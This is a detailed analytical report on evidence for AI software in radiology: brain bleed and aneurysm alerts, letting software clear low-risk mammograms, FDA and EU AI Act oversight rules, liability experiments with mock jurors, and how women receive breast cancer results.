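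AuntMinnie's *Does AI actually improve radiologists' diagnostic performance for ICH?* reports that these radiologists outperformed the software when each worked alone. They therefore had little to learn from it, but that does not explain why reports were no faster. Perhaps the radiologists already prioritized the patients most likely to have a bleed, or did not change their reading order when an alert came.

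*Implementation of Machine Learning Software on the Radiology Worklist* did find a benefit from Aidoc's alerts, but on a different measure. Radiologists using the software were quicker to open scans that showed a bleed. This helps the patient only if the radiologist then tells the treating doctor promptly.

Aidoc's *AI driven triage of intracranial hemorrhage on ED head CT*, the company's summary of another study, says the alerts significantly reduced reporting times. Radiologists took an average of 12.9 minutes to report newly identified bleeds, 16.2 minutes for false alarms and 15.7 minutes for scans the software had not flagged. These figures compare different kinds of patient, and radiologists may report a bleed faster even without an alert because the patient is visibly ill or the treating doctor phones.

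If the alert itself made reporting faster, radiologists should also have reported false alarms faster than unflagged scans, but they did not. One possible reason is that the alerts included key images, so radiologists could recognise a false alarm at a glance and leave the scan in the queue. That would be a useful form of human validation, but the average times cannot show whether it happened.

*AI Head CT Triaging Cuts ER Delays* (Yesil, 2026) summarises a University of Washington study of more than 20,000 emergency visits. A typical report took 201 minutes with the software, down from 214. Patients with a positive result reached a hospital bed after a median of 423.5 minutes, and those with a negative result after 523. The 13 minutes saved on reports cannot account for this difference of nearly 100 minutes, although Yesil attributes it to faster reading. Patients with a bleed are more seriously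 ill, so hospitals have reason to admit them sooner with or without the software. The software's sensitivity was 79.3%, so it missed about one bleed in five, and those scans would have kept their place in the queue or moved down.

A study by Petry and colleagues, included in *Systematic review of commercial artificial intelligence tools*, found that the mean hospital stay for patients with a brain bleed fell from 10.92 to 9.62 days after one hospital introduced alerts. Reading a scan minutes earlier could occasionally prevent a serious decline, but an average drop of 1.3 days seems too large for the alerts alone to explain. Overall, alerts can speed up the first look at a scan, but the evidence that they help patients recover is weak.

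### Northwell's silent test

Researchers at Northwell Health, a New York hospital network, tested Aidoc's software for detecting brain aneurysms, bulges in an artery that can burst. Russo's *AI catches aneurysms hiding in brain scans* reports that they ran the software in what they call "shadow mode". It analysed 3,856 CT angiograms from everyday care while radiologists read the same scans as usual, without seeing its results. Where the software and the radiologists disagreed, independent specialist neuroradiologists reviewed the images to decide which was right.

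| | Software | Radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 84.6% | 71.8% |
| Positive predictive value | 78.2% | 92.7% |
| Aneurysms only they found | 55 | 30 |
| False alarms | 46 | about 11 |

The published percentages imply that the software and the radiologists both found another 110 aneurysms, and that radiologists raised about 11 false alarms. Adding the 55 aneurysms that only the software found to the 140 that radiologists reported would increase detection by 39%. The headline of Imaging Technology News' *Real-World Study* (2026) says the software helped radiologists detect more aneurysms, but it did not help them during the study, so the 39% is a potential gain.

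Running the software silently made its comparison with the radiologists unusually clean. Both judged the same scans, so differences between patients cannot explain the result, although they could in the English stroke evaluation. The radiologists also did their normal work without seeing the software's results, so they could not copy it or react against it.

Someone would have had to check 101 new alerts to add the 55 aneurysms, or about one alert for every 38 scans. More than half of these alerts were right, a far higher yield than in GEMINI, where senior readers did 122 reviews for each cancer found. If no one had checked the alerts, the 46 false alarms would also have gone into patients' reports.

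The test probably overstates the sensitivity of both the software and the radiologists, because the experts reviewed only disagreements between them and so could not count aneurysms that both missed. The software found 110 of the 140 aneurysms that radiologists reported, or 79%. If it also found 79% of those the radiologists missed, its 55 additional aneurysms would come from a total of about 70, giving a rough estimate of 15 that both missed. The sensitivities would then be about 79% for the software and 67% for the radiologists. If small aneurysms are hard for both to find, the number missed is probably higher.

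Results also varied by department. Among patients staying in hospital, the software found 18 additional aneurysms and raised seven false alarms. Among outpatients, it found only four additional aneurysms and raised more than four false alarms. Northwell could reasonably switch on the alerts for inpatients and leave them off for outpatients. Other hospitals would have to run their own tests, because their patients and equipment differ. *Inconsistency of AI in intracranial aneurysm detection* reports that changes in X-ray dose and in how a scanner builds its images can affect the results of Aidoc's software. In London, Kelly and colleagues ran Google's mammogram software silently and found, before any extra flags reached a reader, that its threshold was out of date.

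### How radiologists would respond to the alerts

The gain would reach 39% only if radiologists accepted all 55 correct alerts and still found the 30 aneurysms that the software missed. A silent test cannot show whether they would do either. In a hypothetical case where they accepted 40 of the 55 alerts but overlooked 10 of the 30 aneurysms because no alert came, the gain would be 30 aneurysms, or 21%. Readers in the mammogram studies made both kinds of mistake. Radiologists might also accept some of the 46 false alarms.

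*Assessing workflow impact and clinical utility of AI-assisted brain aneurysm detection* found that readers who had aneurysm software did not perform better or read faster. So software that can find aneurysms radiologists miss does not necessarily improve their results when they see its output.

A randomised trial called IDEAL is designed to measure the response directly. Its protocol, *Assessing the Impact of an Artificial Intelligence-Based Model for Intracranial Aneurysm Detection*, compares real software with a sham version that finds almost no aneurysms but raises about as many false alarms:

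| | Real software | Sham software |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with an aneurysm whom it flags | 93% | 2% |
| Patients without one whom it clears | 79% | 80% |

Both groups of radiologists have a program on the screen and false marks to dismiss, so a difference in their results should come from the real software's correct marks. However, radiologists using the sham software may soon notice that it never marks the aneurysms they find themselves. They could also take the absence of a mark as reassurance and miss aneurysms they would have found unaided, which would make the trial exaggerate the real software's benefit over ordinary reading. Adding a group with no software would show how large that effect is.

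### Whether patients benefit from the additional aneurysms

Many of the aneurysms that only the software found at Northwell were among the smallest. The American clearance for Aidoc's product covers flagging aneurysms larger than 5 mm, according to *Inconsistency of AI in intracranial aneurysm detection*. Pina Sanelli, the Northwell study's senior author, argues that finding small ones early lets doctors assess the risk, monitor them and treat some before they burst. But many aneurysms never cause symptoms, so finding more of them risks overdiagnosis, which could mean years of scans or a risky operation. O'Sullivan (2026) notes in *AI complements radiologists to help improve brain aneurysm detection* that further research is needed to show whether finding more aneurysms improves patients' outcomes.

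A hospital running a silent test also has a duty to tell a patient's doctor when an expert confirms an aneurysm that is missing from the report, even though the software is not yet used in patient care. Before the test starts, the hospital should decide how quickly experts will review disagreements between the software and the reports, and who will contact the patients.

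## Whether software may clear a scan alone: proposals, device rules and liability

In all the hospitals described so far, at least one clinician eventually looked at every scan, whatever the software's result. But Mitchell Katz, chief executive of New York City's public hospital system, has proposed that software read breast screening images first and radiologists check only those it finds abnormal, *Hospital CEO Says He Would Replace Radiologists with AI Right Now* reports. The proposal appeals partly because it could save money, as radiologists have become more expensive with growing demand for imaging, according to Radiology Business' *CEO of America’s largest public hospital system*. AuntMinnie's *ARRS* reports that Jack Brunner, director of radiology for Los Angeles County's health services, called Katz's suggestion unrealistic and unhelpful.

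European researchers have studied a more limited proposal. Software would clear only the mammograms with the lowest scores, and radiologists would read the rest.

### The case for leaving some mammograms unread

More than 99% of screening mammograms show no cancer, so radiologists spend most of their screening time reading scans of healthy women. Their workload is also growing. *A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation* cites a study of more than 35,000 academic radiologists whose billed work rose by 60% between 2008 and 2020. If software could identify the mammograms least likely to show cancer, radiologists could spend their time on the others.

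The largest test of this idea comes from Norway. Hovda, Larsen and colleagues (2025), in *Retrospective evaluation of a CE-marked AI system, including 1,017,208 mammography screening examinations*, ran a version of Vara, the program from PRAIM, on mammograms from ten centres between 2004 and 2021. Two radiologists had read each mammogram at the time. Screening had found 5,977 cancers, and another 1,812 women had an interval cancer within two years. The table divides the mammograms by score, using the study's cumulative figures:

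| Software's score | Mammograms | Cancers found at screening | Mammograms per cancer found | Interval cancers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest 50% | 508,604 | 21 | about 24,200 | 342 |
| 50–70% | 203,442 | 86 | about 2,400 | 283 |
| 70–80% | 101,721 | 93 | about 1,100 | 213 |
| 80–90% | 101,721 | 223 | about 460 | 278 |
| Highest 10% | 101,721 | 5,554 | 18 | 696 |

Whether software may clear scans alone depends heavily on the threshold. A service that left the lowest-scoring 50% unread would miss one of these cancers for about every 48,000 women screened. Raising the cut-off from 50% to 70% would miss one more for every 2,400 additional unread mammograms, and raising it from 80% to 90% would miss one more for every 460. Katz's version might be close to that last step, because radiologists would see only the mammograms the software found abnormal.

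Suppose a service screens 10,000 women and lets the software clear the 70% with the lowest scores. Radiologists would no longer read those 7,000 mammograms, which saves 14,000 readings. At the Norwegian rates, they would have found about one cancer among these women, and another six women would have had an interval cancer after radiologists cleared them. Among the other 3,000 women, whose mammograms still have two readers, screening would find cancer in about 58, and 12 would have an interval cancer.

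Two radiologists therefore found only about one in seven of the cancers diagnosed within two years in the low-scoring group. Some of the others were probably invisible or not yet present at screening, so not all of them were human errors. But having radiologists read these mammograms still protects the women much less than they might assume.

Finding that one cancer takes between about 60 and 280 hours of radiologists' time. The lower figure assumes 16 seconds per mammogram, the median time PRAIM's radiologists spent on those with a "normal" label, and the higher one assumes 50 mammograms an hour, the speed given in the MASAI papers. Low-risk mammograms are quicker to read, so leaving PRAIM's "normal" mammograms unread would remove nearly 60% of the readings but only about 40% of the reading time, based on PRAIM's medians.

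The women would also avoid needless recalls. In PRAIM, radiologists recalled 95 women with a "normal" label for each cancer they found.

Other studies give different estimates of the share of cancers missed. In Hovda and colleagues' study, leaving the lowest-scoring 70% of scans unread would have missed 1.8% of the cancers found at screening. The figure was 0.3% in an earlier study described in AuntMinnie's *AI software can cut screening mammography workload*. *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* (2026) reports 2.7% for a Norwegian study of 30,724 tomosynthesis examinations. At Norway's detection rate, this range is 0.2 to 1.6 missed cancers per 10,000 women.

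### A Spanish trial of the whole arrangement

AITIC, a trial led by Esperanza Elías-Cabot in Córdoba, tested such a rule on new mammograms from 31,301 women between 2022 and 2024. Mammograms that Transpara, the program used in MASAI, classed as low risk were counted as normal without a radiologist reading them. Two radiologists with software support read the rest. Allegretto's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* reports that this cut the radiologists' workload by 63.6% compared with ordinary double reading. Cancers found rose from 6.3 to 7.3 per 1,000 women and recalls rose from 4.8% to 5.5%, which is ten more cancers and about 70 more recalls per 10,000 women.

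The trial is better evidence for the whole arrangement than for leaving low-risk mammograms unread. Radiologists cannot find a cancer in a mammogram they don't read, so they must have found the additional cancers in the mammograms they read with software support. A service could get that benefit and still have someone read the low-risk mammograms.

The trial may not have left any woman to the software alone either. The difference in detection was statistically significant (p < 0.001), but chance would produce a difference of this size about three times in ten between two separate groups of about 15,650 women. The researchers therefore probably applied both strategies to the same women, in which case radiologists still read the mammograms that the software had cleared.

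### Objections and replies

The cancers that software would miss can be serious. Of the 107 cancers in the lowest-scoring 70% of Norwegian mammograms, 91 were invasive, and these were nearly as likely to have reached the lymph nodes as the invasive cancers with the highest scores (18% against 21%). Twelve of the misses would be the hardest to defend, because both radiologists had independently rated the mammogram at least 3 on a five-point scale of suspicion.

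Defenders can reply that this was 12 women in a million, and that radiologists also clear visible cancers. Health services already accept some delayed diagnoses to save resources. England, for example, screens women every three years, and Norway every two.

Another worry is that one program repeats the same mistake in every hospital, whereas human readers differ in what they miss. The Norwegian results give some support to this. Asymmetry, an area that looks different from the same place in the other breast, was the main feature in 35% of the low-scoring invasive cancers but only 14% of the highest-scoring ones. The software was also somewhat less accurate at the centres with GE or Philips machines than at those with Siemens or Hologic machines. A service could keep a human reader for the machines and groups of women where the software does worse, but it would first have to identify those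 machines and groups.

Errors would also take longer to find. In London, Kelly and colleagues had to correct a threshold that flagged too many women. If a new X-ray machine instead lowered the scores, the software would clear too many women, and no reader would see their mammograms. Having radiologists read a random sample of the cleared mammograms would do little to help. If a service cleared 70,000 women a year and radiologists read 5% of their mammograms, or 3,500, they would find one cancer every two years at the Norwegian rate.

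Monitoring the share of mammograms that fall below the threshold would be faster. If that share moved from 70% to 80% in a week, the service could immediately stop letting the software clear scans alone. This monitoring would not detect a fault that affected only the scores of women with cancer. Interval cancers and the next screening round would reveal such a fault months or years later.

Besides looking for cancer, readers also notice blurred images and see from the paperwork when a woman has reported a lump. Hovda and colleagues left out 4,317 examinations that had led to a recall for symptoms or poor images, and their software could process only examinations with exactly four images. A mammographer could check the images and send those of every woman with a symptom to a human reader. This would answer the objection fairly well, but it would reduce the saving.

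A compromise is to have one person read the low-risk mammograms, as in MASAI. In the example of 10,000 women, this would save 7,000 readings instead of 14,000 and probably keep most of the chance of finding the one cancer. Whether the remaining 7,000 readings are worthwhile depends on what else the readers could do. A service with enough staff has little reason to give them up. Where women wait weeks for results or an assessment appointment, readers might help more women by spending those hours on other work.

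### Evidence for a decision

A randomised trial would provide the most direct evidence, but it would have to be very large. If every missed cancer in the 70% example became an interval cancer, the rate would rise by 6%, from about 17.8 to 18.9 per 10,000 women. Ruling out a rise of that size by the usual statistical standards would, on a rough calculation, require more than two million women in each group, compared with about 53,000 in MASAI. A smaller trial could detect a serious failure, but not the modest loss that supporters of the proposal expect.

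A silent test like Northwell's could measure that loss without putting women at risk. Researchers would fix the threshold in advance, run the current version of the software on new mammograms, and count the cancers that radiologists found among the women it would have cleared. The Norwegian study made this count with old mammograms, but it set its cut-offs after scoring them all, so it could not show whether a threshold chosen beforehand would stay at 70% on new machines.

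The researchers would also need to follow the women for several years, because the harm depends on how far a missed cancer has grown by the time someone finds it. If the results were good, a service could begin with the lowest half of the scores and raise the threshold only after checking the interval cancers. Comparing that service with one that keeps a single reader would be more useful than comparing it only with double reading.

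### What an American triage clearance permits

American law already has a category for software that sorts scans, and it does not allow the software to take any scan away from a reader. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared one such product, Brainomix 360 Triage Stroke, on 26 August 2025 (K251983). It comes from the same company as the software in the English stroke evaluation. Innolitics, which publishes a database of FDA clearances, reproduces the product's intended use and the federal rule that governs it.

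The software analyses plain CT scans of adults within 24 hours of the start of symptoms. If it finds signs of a bleed or a blockage of the internal carotid artery or the M1 segment of the middle cerebral artery, it notifies clinicians through a phone app or a web page. The notification includes compressed preview images, which doctors are not allowed to use for diagnosis. The scan stays in the normal reading queue.

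Clinicians remain "ultimately responsible for reviewing full images per the standard of care", and they must combine the alert with other information about the patient. The product is "not intended to be a rule-out device", so doctors must not treat the absence of an alert as a sign that the arteries are open. All patients in the stroke pathway should have an angiogram whatever the software's result.

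The company's test shows why. Sensitivity was 96.4% for bleeds, but for blocked arteries it was only 69.6% (95% confidence interval 60.7% to 77.7%), with a specificity of 89.6%. If 100 of 1,000 patients had a blocked main artery, the software would send an alert for about 70 of them and about 94 of the other 900. About 30 patients with a blockage would get no alert, and many of them could be candidates for thrombectomy.

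The clearance also excludes some patients, such as those with a stroke in the previous four weeks. The software is unsuitable for scans that show a tumour, an aneurysm or blurring from movement. Staff may know about the earlier stroke, but often nobody knows about a tumour until someone reads the scan. A clinician must therefore check whether the software should have analysed the scan, as well as whether its result is right.

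### Triage, detection and diagnosis in American law

Federal regulations divide this kind of software according to its intended use, so the same neural network could belong to different classes in different products:

| Class | What the software gives the clinician |
|---|---|
| Triage and notification (21 CFR 892.2080) | an alert that a scan may be urgent, with no location marked on the original image |
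| Detection (21 CFR 892.2070) | marks on areas that may be abnormal |
| Diagnosis (21 CFR 892.2060) | an assessment of a lesion already identified, such as how suspicious of cancer it is |
| Detection and diagnosis (21 CFR 892.2090) | both the location and an assessment |

The ban on triage products marking a location may limit automation bias, because a doctor who gets an alert still has to search the scan. But it also means the alert cannot help a doctor who would overlook a faint sign. To sell a triage product, a company must show that the product triages effectively, for example by shortening the time until someone opens an urgent scan. The company must also test how accurate the software is on its own, but the triage rule does not require it to test how accurate clinicians are when they use the software. NICE also lacked evidence on clinicians' accuracy when using stroke software.

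None of the four classes is for software that replaces a clinician's interpretation. ScreenPoint Medical's *What MASAI reinforces about AI in USA screening mammography* accordingly describes the Spanish approach, which the company's product made possible, as a use the FDA has not yet cleared.

For mammograms, the federal Mammography Quality Standards Act also requires a qualified "interpreting physician" to interpret each examination. The physician needs a medical licence and special training, and must read at least 960 examinations every two years to stay qualified, far fewer than the 5,000 a year required in England. The report must name the physician and give a final assessment. So even if New York changed its state rules, as Katz suggests, a physician would still have to check each mammogram before the results were issued.

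The American rule requires only one physician, so software that cleared mammograms alone in the United States would replace the only reader most women have. The Norwegian calculation assumes double reading, and American researchers would have to repeat it for single reading. A lone reader would probably find slightly fewer of the cancers in the low-scoring group, so fewer detections would be lost if software cleared those mammograms. It would also save only one reading per woman instead of two.

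### Human oversight under the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to design "high-risk" systems so that people can effectively oversee them in use. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, remain aware of automation bias, and interpret the output correctly. They must also be able to disregard or reverse the output and stop the system. The oversight must be proportionate to the risk.

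Article 14 of the EU AI Act does not require a person to check every result, except in systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, where two people must confirm a match before anyone acts on it. A screening service could therefore argue that its staff oversee software that clears scans alone if they monitor the results and can switch it off. A regulator could answthat nobody can reverse a wrong result that nobody has seen. The article's wording does not settle which view is right for low-risk mammograms.

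Most medical imaging software counts as high-risk under the EU AI Act. The label applies to a product if EU device law covers it and requires an outside body to assess it before sale. Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* explains that the label covers the vast majority of medical devices that use AI. Makers of these devices must comply with both the AI Act and the Medical Device Regulation.

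When EU lawmakers amended the Act in 2026, the industry tried to change this so that it could meet the requirements through device law alone. Lawmakers refused, and MedTech Europe complained in *AI Act deal lands* (2026) that some industrial products had won an exemption while medical devices had not. But lawmakers did give device makers more time. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the high-risk rules now apply to AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028, instead of 2 August 2027. For stand-alone high-risk systems in fields such as employment and education, the new date is 2 December 2027.

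The amendments also allow the European Commission to relax some duties for products that other laws already regulate. This is meant to avoid duplication where product law protects people at least as well, according to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). Under the new text, set out in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the Commission may limit duties in Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25, and must specify the limits by 2 August 2027. That range includes Article 14, so the oversight rules for imaging software could change before they apply.

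Article 26 of the AI Act requires organisations that use high-risk systems, such as hospitals, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. This article is not among those the European Commission could relax, so a hospital could still have to appoint someone to oversee its mammogram software even if the Commission relaxed the manufacturer's design duties. The Commission has separately proposed making device law the main framework for medical AI, which could further reduce the AI Act's role.

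The Act does not govern English hospitals, where NICE's guidance sets the rule for stroke scans.

### Mock jurors and the missed finding

A patient may sue if a clinician misses something on a scan that the software had flagged. Grayson Baird, Michael Bernstein and colleagues at Brown University tested how potential jurors would judge such a case, in an experiment published in NEJM AI in May 2025. AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* reports that one group of 652 people considered a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed, and another group of 682 considered one who had missed lung cancer.

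The researchers randomly assigned the people in each group to one of five versions of the case. In one version the radiologist had no software. In the others, the software had either missed the abnormality too or flagged it, and some participants also learned how often it was wrong. They then decided whether the radiologist had met the duty of care. The table shows the percentage who sided with the patient or the patient's family:

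| Software's result in the case | Brain bleed | Lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No software | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| Software missed it too | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| Software missed it too, and jurors knew that 1% of its clear results are wrong | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| Software flagged it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| Software flagged it, and jurors knew that 50% of its flags are false | 48.8% | 73.1% |

In the brain bleed case, a correct flag from the software raised the share of people siding with the patient over the radiologist by 16.6 percentage points (p = 0.01). The software's failure to flag the bleed did not clearly help the radiologist (p = 0.33). Bernstein suggests in Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) that people tend to think of AI as "magic" that "gets everything perfect", and so sympathise less with a radiologist who disagrees with it.

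Learning the error rates made the jurors more lenient. In the brain bleed case, the disadvantage of overruling a correct flag disappeared when jurors knew that half of the software's flags were false. In the lung cancer case, the share siding with the patient fell by only 5.6 points. Each version had about 135 participants, so a difference that small could easily be due to chance.

The experiment probably gives the right direction of the effect on American juries but not its exact size. The participants were ordinary people responding to a short description, without the expert witnesses and arguments of a real trial. They also judged only the duty of care, and a patient who sues must usually also prove that the mistake caused the harm.

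It also matters which error rate jurors hear. A "false omission rate" of 1% means that 1% of clear results are wrong, but at England's cancer rate, a useless program that cleared every mammogram would have a rate of only 0.9%. In a screening case, the jury should also hear the software's sensitivity, the share of cancers it detects. If the radiologist had dismissed a flag, the most relevant figure would be the share of women with dismissed flags who turn out to have cancer, which was about one in 25 in London.

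### Careful checking or deference

The jurors' verdicts give radiologists a strong incentive to accept flags. A radiologist who recalls a healthy woman because of a false flag will seldom be sued, but one who dismisses a correct flag may have to explain that decision to a jury. *Radiologist burnout* cites a survey in which over half of breast radiologists said fear of a lawsuit was a source of stress. It also notes that some hospitals permanently store the software's findings with the images, so the flag would be available as evidence.

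Other experiments have had similar results. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) reports an experiment in which 2,000 American adults judged physicians who had accepted or rejected a program's treatment advice and whose patients then came to harm. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) summarises the American evidence as showing that jurors are more likely to blame physicians who reject such advice, then examines legal systems in which court-appointed experts, not jurors, decide liability.

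If readers gave in to this incentive, screening would lose much of the benefit of the human check. If the London arbitrators had accepted every flag from the software to protect themselves, the recall rate would have risen from 3.9% to about 9%. They would have recalled the 93 women whose flagged cancers they dismissed, but also about 2,300 women without cancer.

Radiologists have less legal incentive to agree with the software when it clears a scan than when it flags one. The mock jurors gave the radiologist little credit for agreeing with software that had also missed the abnormality, unless the jurors knew the software's error rate. Readers therefore still have a legal reason to search scans without a flag, which counters the tendency, seen in Taib and colleagues' experiment, to miss cancers that the software has not marked. Because liability mainly encourages readers to defer to flags,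 its likely effect in screening is more needless recalls, not more missed cancers.

Hospitals can make the incentive less one-sided by having readers record why they dismiss a flag. A court can assess a reason such as "unchanged since the last mammogram", and a reader must look at the earlier images before giving it. The department could also check the records later to see which reasons tend to be wrong. Each dismissal would take longer, and the extra time would add up with software that flags one woman in ten.

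Reading the scan before seeing the software's result may also help in court. Bernstein and colleagues tested this in a second experiment with nearly 300 mock jurors, which Penn State announced in March 2026 in *How AI-integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*. In both versions of the case, the radiologist missed a brain bleed that the software had flagged. AuntMinnie's *Can AI reduce malpractice risk for radiologists?* reports that jurors were more likely to accept that the radiologist had met the duty of care if the radiologist had read the scan once without the software and once with it. Yet in Pesapane's experiment, reading first hardly reduced the number of wrong suggestions that radiologists followed. A hospital that adopts a second reading for legal protection could therefore use more of its radiologists' time without making its results much more accurate.

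If software cleared a scan alone, there would be no reader to sue, so the patient would have to sue the hospital that chose the threshold or the company that made the product. Radiologists disagree about who should be responsible even when they read the scan themselves. In a European survey cited in *Radiologist burnout*, 41% expected the radiologist to be legally responsible for harm involving AI, and another 41% preferred to share responsibility with the manufacturer. Companies currently have a good reason to keep a clinician involved, since labels such as Brainomix's make that clinician responsible for the final reading. Before a hospital lets software clear mammograms alone, it should settle in writing who will compensate a woman whose cancer the software missed.

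## Telling a woman the result of breast screening and diagnosis

In England, a woman with a clear mammogram gets her result by letter, without speaking to a clinician. A screening service could therefore leave its result letters almost unchanged if software cleared mammograms without a human reader. Clinicians usually give results in person only after a biopsy. The numbers in the table are rounded from the English cancer and recall rates.

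| Message | Who delivers it | How | Women per 1,000 screened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear result | the screening service | letter | about 960 |
| Recall for more tests | the screening service | letter | about 40 |
| Biopsy result showing cancer | a clinician with a specialist nurse | in person | about 9 |
| Treatment options | usually a breast surgeon, with the nurse | in person, often over more than one appointment | about 9 |

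The recall letter is the first message likely to frighten a woman. It can explain that three in four recalled women turn out not to have cancer, but she cannot ask questions as she could on the phone. The advantage of a letter is that she can reread it, show it to someone and choose when to ring the clinic. Lack of staff is a weaker reason to prefer one, because ten-minute phone calls to the 68,664 women referred for further checks in 2023–24 would have taken about 11,400 hours, or the work of roughly seven full-time staff for the whole of England.

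### How clinicians learn to break bad news

Many doctors and nurses who give cancer diagnoses learn a method called SPIKES, which Baile, Buckman and colleagues set out in *SPIKES—A Six-Step Protocol for Delivering Bad News* (2000). Suppose the 56-year-old woman who accepted her screening invitation has since had a biopsy, and it shows a 15 mm invasive cancer. The clinician would go through these steps:

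| Step | What the clinician does |
|---|---|
| Setting | finds a private room, sits down and asks whether she wants someone with her |
| Perception | asks what she already understands about why she had the biopsy |
| Invitation | asks how much she wants to know now |
| Knowledge | warns her that the news is bad, then gives it in plain words, a little at a time |
| Emotions | pauses, acknowledges her reaction and waits before going on |
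| Strategy and summary | agrees on what happens next and checks what she has understood |

The clinician can adapt the conversation to the woman's answers, which is not possible in a letter. A woman who expects to hear that the lump is harmless needs a different beginning from one who has already guessed that it is cancer.

The method comes from clinical experience, and there is little evidence that teaching it helps patients. A Cochrane review led by Philippa Moore (2018) covered 17 randomised trials of communication training in cancer care. Trained staff asked more open questions and showed more empathy, but the reviewers found no clear improvement in patients' mental health or satisfaction.

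Experiments have tested the clinician's manner more directly. In *Can 40 Seconds of Compassion Reduce Patient Anxiety?* (1999), Fogarty, Curbow and colleagues randomly assigned 210 women, 123 of them breast cancer survivors, to watch one of two videos of a cancer consultation. Women who saw the version with a short compassionate passage were less anxious afterwards, but both groups remembered little of the medical information. Sep, van Osch and colleagues (2014) showed 50 healthy women a video of a doctor giving bad news. They remembered more when the doctor added reassurance, such as a promise not to abandon the patient.

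A kind manner probably reduces distress and may help a woman take in what she hears, but none of the women in these experiments was receiving her own diagnosis. The reassuring words were also scripted, so the experiments cannot show whether they would comfort a woman less if she knew a program had written them.

### Keeping the breast or removing it

Suppose further tests find no cancer in the woman's lymph nodes. The surgeon can remove the tumour with a margin of healthy tissue, usually followed by radiotherapy to the rest of the breast, or remove the whole breast (mastectomy). Veronesi, Cascinelli and colleagues (2002) reported 20-year results from a randomised trial in Milan that compared the two in 701 women with tumours of up to 2 cm:

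| Within 20 years | Breast-conserving surgery with radiotherapy | Mastectomy |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer returned in the same breast or at the site of surgery | 8.8% | 2.3% |
| Died of breast cancer | 26.1% | 24.3% |
| Died of any cause | 41.7% | 41.2% |

The trial used a more extensive mastectomy than surgeons usually do now, and better drugs have since made recurrence less common. But other trials have also found similar survival after the two treatments, so she has little reason to choose between them on survival. If women keep the breast instead of having it removed at the start, the cancer will return there in six or seven more of every 100 at the trial's rates, and most of those women will then need a mastectomy.

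How she weighs these outcomes depends on what she cares about. Radiotherapy usually means daily hospital visits for one to three weeks, which is hard for someone who lives far away or cares for a sick husband. She may need a second operation if the removed tissue has cancer at its edge. With a mastectomy she can probably avoid radiotherapy, but she must decide whether to have the breast reconstructed. She may want the breast removed so that she worries less about the cancer coming back, or she may find losing it worse than a slightly higher risk of recurrence.

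An image score cannot settle this choice, because it estimates the chance that a mammogram shows cancer, and after the biopsy she already knows she has it. Better software might measure the tumour more precisely or predict recurrence, which could matter a great deal. Tumour size matters because a tumour that is large compared with the breast can make breast-conserving surgery impractical. But when both operations are possible, two women with identical scans can reasonably choose differently.

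A decision aid, as well as a clinician, can help a woman work out what she wants. Decision aids are leaflets, videos or programs that explain the options and include questions about what matters to the patient. A Cochrane review by Stacey, Lewis and colleagues (2024) found that people who used them knew more about their options and were more likely to choose in line with their values. If the woman used one before her appointment, the surgeon would have more time to discuss her answers.

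### When the result appears online first

In the United States, a woman may read her biopsy report before anyone calls her. Hospitals release results through patient portals, websites or apps where patients can see their medical records. Many hospitals used to hold back sensitive results, such as biopsies that suggested cancer, until a clinician had seen them. A federal rule under the 21st Century Cures Act largely ended this in April 2021.

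The rule's exception for preventing harm does not cover a blanket delay of several days so that clinicians can review results, according to the government's *FAQ Topics*. Another page says a hospital can probably still delay a result if the individual patient asks it to. The government has withdrawn a formal exception for such preferences, the law firm Reed Smith notes, so a hospital that waits at a patient's request has only this guidance to rely on.

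Some states have chosen a delay for all patients. Since 1 September 2025, Texas has required a 72-hour wait before the electronic release of results that show or suggest cancer, and Kentucky and California also allow delays, according to Reed Smith. The Texas law covers pathology and radiology reports with "a reasonable likelihood" of showing a malignancy, according to an analysis published by the Texas Legislature. It restricts only electronic release, so a doctor can still phone the patient on the first day, but if nobody phones, she will learn the same news alone three days later.

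Medical groups want more room to delay releasing results to patients. AMGA (2025), an American association of medical groups, wrote to the government that automatically releasing sensitive results before physicians can review them "continues to cause patient harm". Novant Health's *When test results outpace care* (2026) describes how Minnie Hughes learned from her patient portal that she had stage 3 breast cancer and found the information confusing. She was harmed, but both documents argue for a policy change, and one story cannot show how often this happens.

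Most patients who answer surveys want their results at once:

| | Survey of 2022 | Survey of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Patients or carers | 8,139 at four medical centres | 13,898 at one medical centre |
| Response rate | 18.8% | 19.6% |
| Want, or plan to view, future results immediately | 95.7% | 88.3% |
| More worried after viewing | 7.5% | 4.6% |

*Perspectives of Patients About Immediate Access to Test Results* (Steitz, Turer and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey in which about one in six respondents with abnormal results became more worried, but 95.3% of that group still wanted immediate release. In the survey reported in *Patient Anxiety About Immediately Released Laboratory Test Results* (Suresh, Steitz and colleagues, 2026), nearly 80% of patients whose anxiety had increased planned to look at their results immediately next time.

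These surveys are good evidence against delaying all results, but weaker evidence about cancer diagnoses. Most of the results were for more routine tests, and the abnormal ones included results such as an abnormal cholesterol level. Suresh and colleagues found that patients who had a test that could diagnose cancer were more likely to become more anxious (odds ratio 1.55, interval 1.13 to 2.10). If about 4.5% of other patients became more anxious, about 7% of these patients would have. But they include patients who learned they did not have cancer, so the figure for those who learned they did is probably much higher. Patients had also already seen their results when they reported how anxious they had been while waiting, which may have affected their memory.

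Patients have more trouble understanding their results than the low rates of worry suggest. The 2024 American survey *Patient-Reported Experiences With Viewing and Understanding Test Results in Patient Portals* found that about two-thirds of patients who viewed an immediately released result said they understood what it showed and what it meant for their care. Only one-third of patients could choose how to get their results.

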